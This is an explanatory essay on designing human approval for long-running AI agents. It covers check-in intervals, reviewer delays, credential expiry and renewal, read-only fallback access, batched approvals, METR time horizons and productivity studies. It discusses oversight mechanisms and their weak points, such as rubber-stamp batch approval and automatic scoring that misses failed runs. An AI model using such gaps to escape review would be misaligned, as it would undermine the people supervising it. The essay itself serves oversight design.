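Half an hour may be an optimistic estimate of how long a person takes to answer. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) uses it as a reference value because people typically take tens of minutes to answer email, but notes that reviews of agents' code can take hours. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, from five coding agents. Those from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. The data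 cover public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, where reviewers may have had other jobs and no duty to answer quickly. A pull request is also usually finished work, so the agent may not have been waiting for the answer.

At night, the wait depends on when people sleep. Suppose the company gives the database agent a four-hour credential at 18:00 and requires the engineer to renew it. The credential expires at 22:00, but she gets to work at 08:00 and reads the request at 09:00. The agent has worked for four hours and been idle for eleven, so a job that needed one night now needs several.

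The formula for the best interval can include the work lost by waiting. If each idle hour costs v in delayed work, a check-in with a wait of w hours costs c + vw instead of c. T then counts only working hours, assuming that errors do no further harm while the agent is paused. At an invented $20 per idle hour, a 30-minute wait doubles the cost of a check-in to $20, and the best interval for a careful engineer rises from 3.2 hours to 4.5. An 11-hour wait raises the cost to $230 and the interval to about 15 hours. That is longer than the night, so at these values a question at midnight is worth asking only if somebody is awake to answer it.

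#### One person and many agents

Twenty agents with hourly check-ins produce a request every three minutes on average. If each request takes six minutes to answer properly, answering them all requires two people doing nothing else. A single reviewer would fall further behind all day unless she started answering requests without reading them.

Sending fewer cases to people often saves more time than speeding up the agent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a simple formula, not based on measurements, that multiplies the wait for a person by the share of cases that need one, then adds the automatic processing time to get the average time per case. If processing takes two minutes, the wait is 30 minutes and a fifth of cases need a person, the average is eight minutes. Halving the share of cases that people review saves three minutes, while making the agent twice as fast saves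 one.

The number of cases people need to review depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

A company that tracks waiting times must also avoid rewarding people for answering too fast. For systems that call in a person when something goes wrong, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates the time a person takes to acknowledge the request from the time they take to gain competent control of the task. It also recommends recording what the agent does during the delay. If an engineer acknowledges a message in ten seconds but understands the problem twenty minutes later, only the second figure shows how long the task went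 without effective supervision.

#### Waiting is cheap for the computer

Choi and Joshi measured how paused agents affect the server that runs their model. The server keeps a working record of each agent's conversation in fast memory that other agents could use. In their test, keeping the records of 72 paused agents there reduced the work completed for active agents by 41%. Discarding the records avoided this but made the first response after a pause take about 0.7 seconds instead of 0.07. Moving the records to ordinary memory was often a good compromise.

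The tests used artificial wait lengths and one family of models. Still, less than a second hardly matters after a half-hour wait, so computing overhead is not a strong reason to make people answer sooner. A pause matters mainly because it delays work.

That delay is often acceptable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, found that 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Of 20 cases studied through interviews, only 5 needed real-time responses, for example because the agent talked to people on the phone. Many of the systems that could respond slowly do background work that people previously did more slowly still. However, a system that can take minutes to respond may not be able to wait overnight.

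### Ways to keep working

#### Asking before the authority expires

An agent whose credential expires at 22:00 can ask for an extension at 21:00, while the engineer is probably still awake. If she answers within the hour, the agent loses no time, and if she doesn't, its authority still ends at 22:00.

Asking earlier means the approval is based on an older report. If a person approves an extension at 21:00 that runs until 02:00, the information behind it will be five hours old by the end. The request should therefore go out only early enough for most answers to arrive in time. If nine in ten arrive within 40 minutes, asking three hours ahead gains little and makes the approval less current.

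As with the machinery order, an important change should cancel the approval. If a backup failed at 21:40, the agent would have to ask again, even though the engineer had said yes at 21:10.

#### Continuing with less access

If the engineer hasn't answered by 22:00, the agent could lose permission to change anything but keep permission to read. It could then compare the finished copies with the originals, list the missing rows and prepare a report for the morning. The engineer would have better information when she decides, and less of the waiting time would be wasted.

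An agent with read-only access to customer records can still leak them if it can send messages, so the company should also remove its access to email and the internet. The read-only credential needs its own end date, or it will become the permanent access that the time limit was meant to prevent.

Some systems let an agent get on with other work while one action awaits approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the action's exact details and gives the agent a reference number. When a person approves, the system resumes from the saved point, so the details can't have changed since the request. It should first check whether circumstances have changed during the wait.

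An agent can also do all its work on a copy and leave the result for someone to accept. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has pull requests ready for review in the morning. No one has to wake up to renew the agent's authority, and a person still reviews the work before it is used. This suits code and documents better than the database move, where the final switch has to happen on the live system.

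#### Answering requests in batches

A company can collect the requests from twenty agents and show them to a person once an hour, instead of interrupting her every three minutes. She may also notice patterns she would miss when seeing requests one at a time, such as twelve agents failing because of the same faulty server.

Requests in an hourly batch wait 30 minutes on average before the reviewer sees them. If the agents stop while they wait, they again lose a third of their time. Batching works better when agents ask early. If every agent asks at least 90 minutes before its authority ends, even a request that just misses one batch leaves the reviewer half an hour to answer after the next.

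Large batches also make careless approval more likely, since she could approve twenty requests in seconds with a single "approve all" button. The company could group requests that are alike, such as extensions for twelve identical comparison jobs, and keep the unusual ones separate.

### How long agents now work

Waiting matters more as agents take on longer tasks. A common measure of the length of task a model can handle is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as about 12 hours. METR had no figures for several newer models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with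 its current tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast would finish a 12-hour task in three hours. Hourly check-ins would interrupt it twice, and two 30-minute waits would make the job a third longer.

At the 50% horizon, the agent fails as often as it succeeds. If failures occurred at a constant rate, that would mean one for every 17 hours of human work, or about one every four hours for an agent working four times as fast. But METR's results suggest that failures depend heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An early check-in could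 save hours of useless work on a task the agent always fails, but would only delay one it always completes.

Many failed benchmark runs would simply leave a job unfinished, so failure rates also don't measure how often an agent makes harmful errors. Automatic scoring can miss failures, too. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successful. A person who checks only whether a long job passed its tests would miss these failures.

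The Bun project lasted much longer than any of METR's tasks. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, and at one stage 64 agents were working at once. The agents recorded 6,502 sets of changes, 695 of them in the busiest hour. A person who spent one minute reviewing each set would have needed about 108 hours.

Sumner spent about three hours working out the translation rules with the model before it wrote any code, and tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At least two other agents checked each change for faults, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks. For most of the 11 days, Sumner also watched the workflows, read their output and had the process changed when he found a problem.

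The 11-day run is good evidence that agents can sustain a long project, but not that they can work for 11 days without supervision. It also wasn't an independent test, since Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and gave him early access to the model. His method resembles the division between software that checks actions and a person who decides how the job should proceed. The method also took up much of an expert's attention for a week and a half.

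*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Does asking less often get more done?

Anthropic reports that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode, which asks for approval far less often, produce about 25% more pull requests. But the company compared people who had chosen auto mode with people who hadn't, and the first group may have been more productive already, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the work lost to approval prompts.

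Evidence from another company suggests that such differences can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Before they took up AI coding tools, the early adopters were already producing more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. If auto mode attracts similar people, a 25% gap could appear even if removing the prompts had no effect.

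To avoid this problem, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and accounted for general trends using coworkers whose AI use did not change. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with experience. Ten months after setting a goal of doubling output per engineer, the company had nearly reached it. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers still chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also placed no limits on spending for AI tools, so its results are probably better than average.

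Other studies that He and colleagues cite found different effects. In randomized trials, people completed isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. Experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI in one field study, and a public-sector study found no significant change. Among 16,223 Microsoft engineers, pull requests were about 40% higher in each person's heaviest weeks of AI use, though people may also use AI more when they have more work.

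All of these studies measure the effects of using AI, and no independent study appears to have isolated the effect of having the AI ask people fewer questions. A company could test this by randomly assigning similar jobs to check-ins every one, four or twelve hours. It would measure how much of the work was still in use a month later, the cost of repairing mistakes and the hours people spent answering. Counting only pull requests would make the longest interval look best even if much of the extra work was bad.

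He and colleagues found that as output grew, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review had not caused visible damage by April 2026. But if finished work has to wait in a queue for human review, an agent that saves half an hour by not asking a person at midnight may only reach that queue half an hour sooner.
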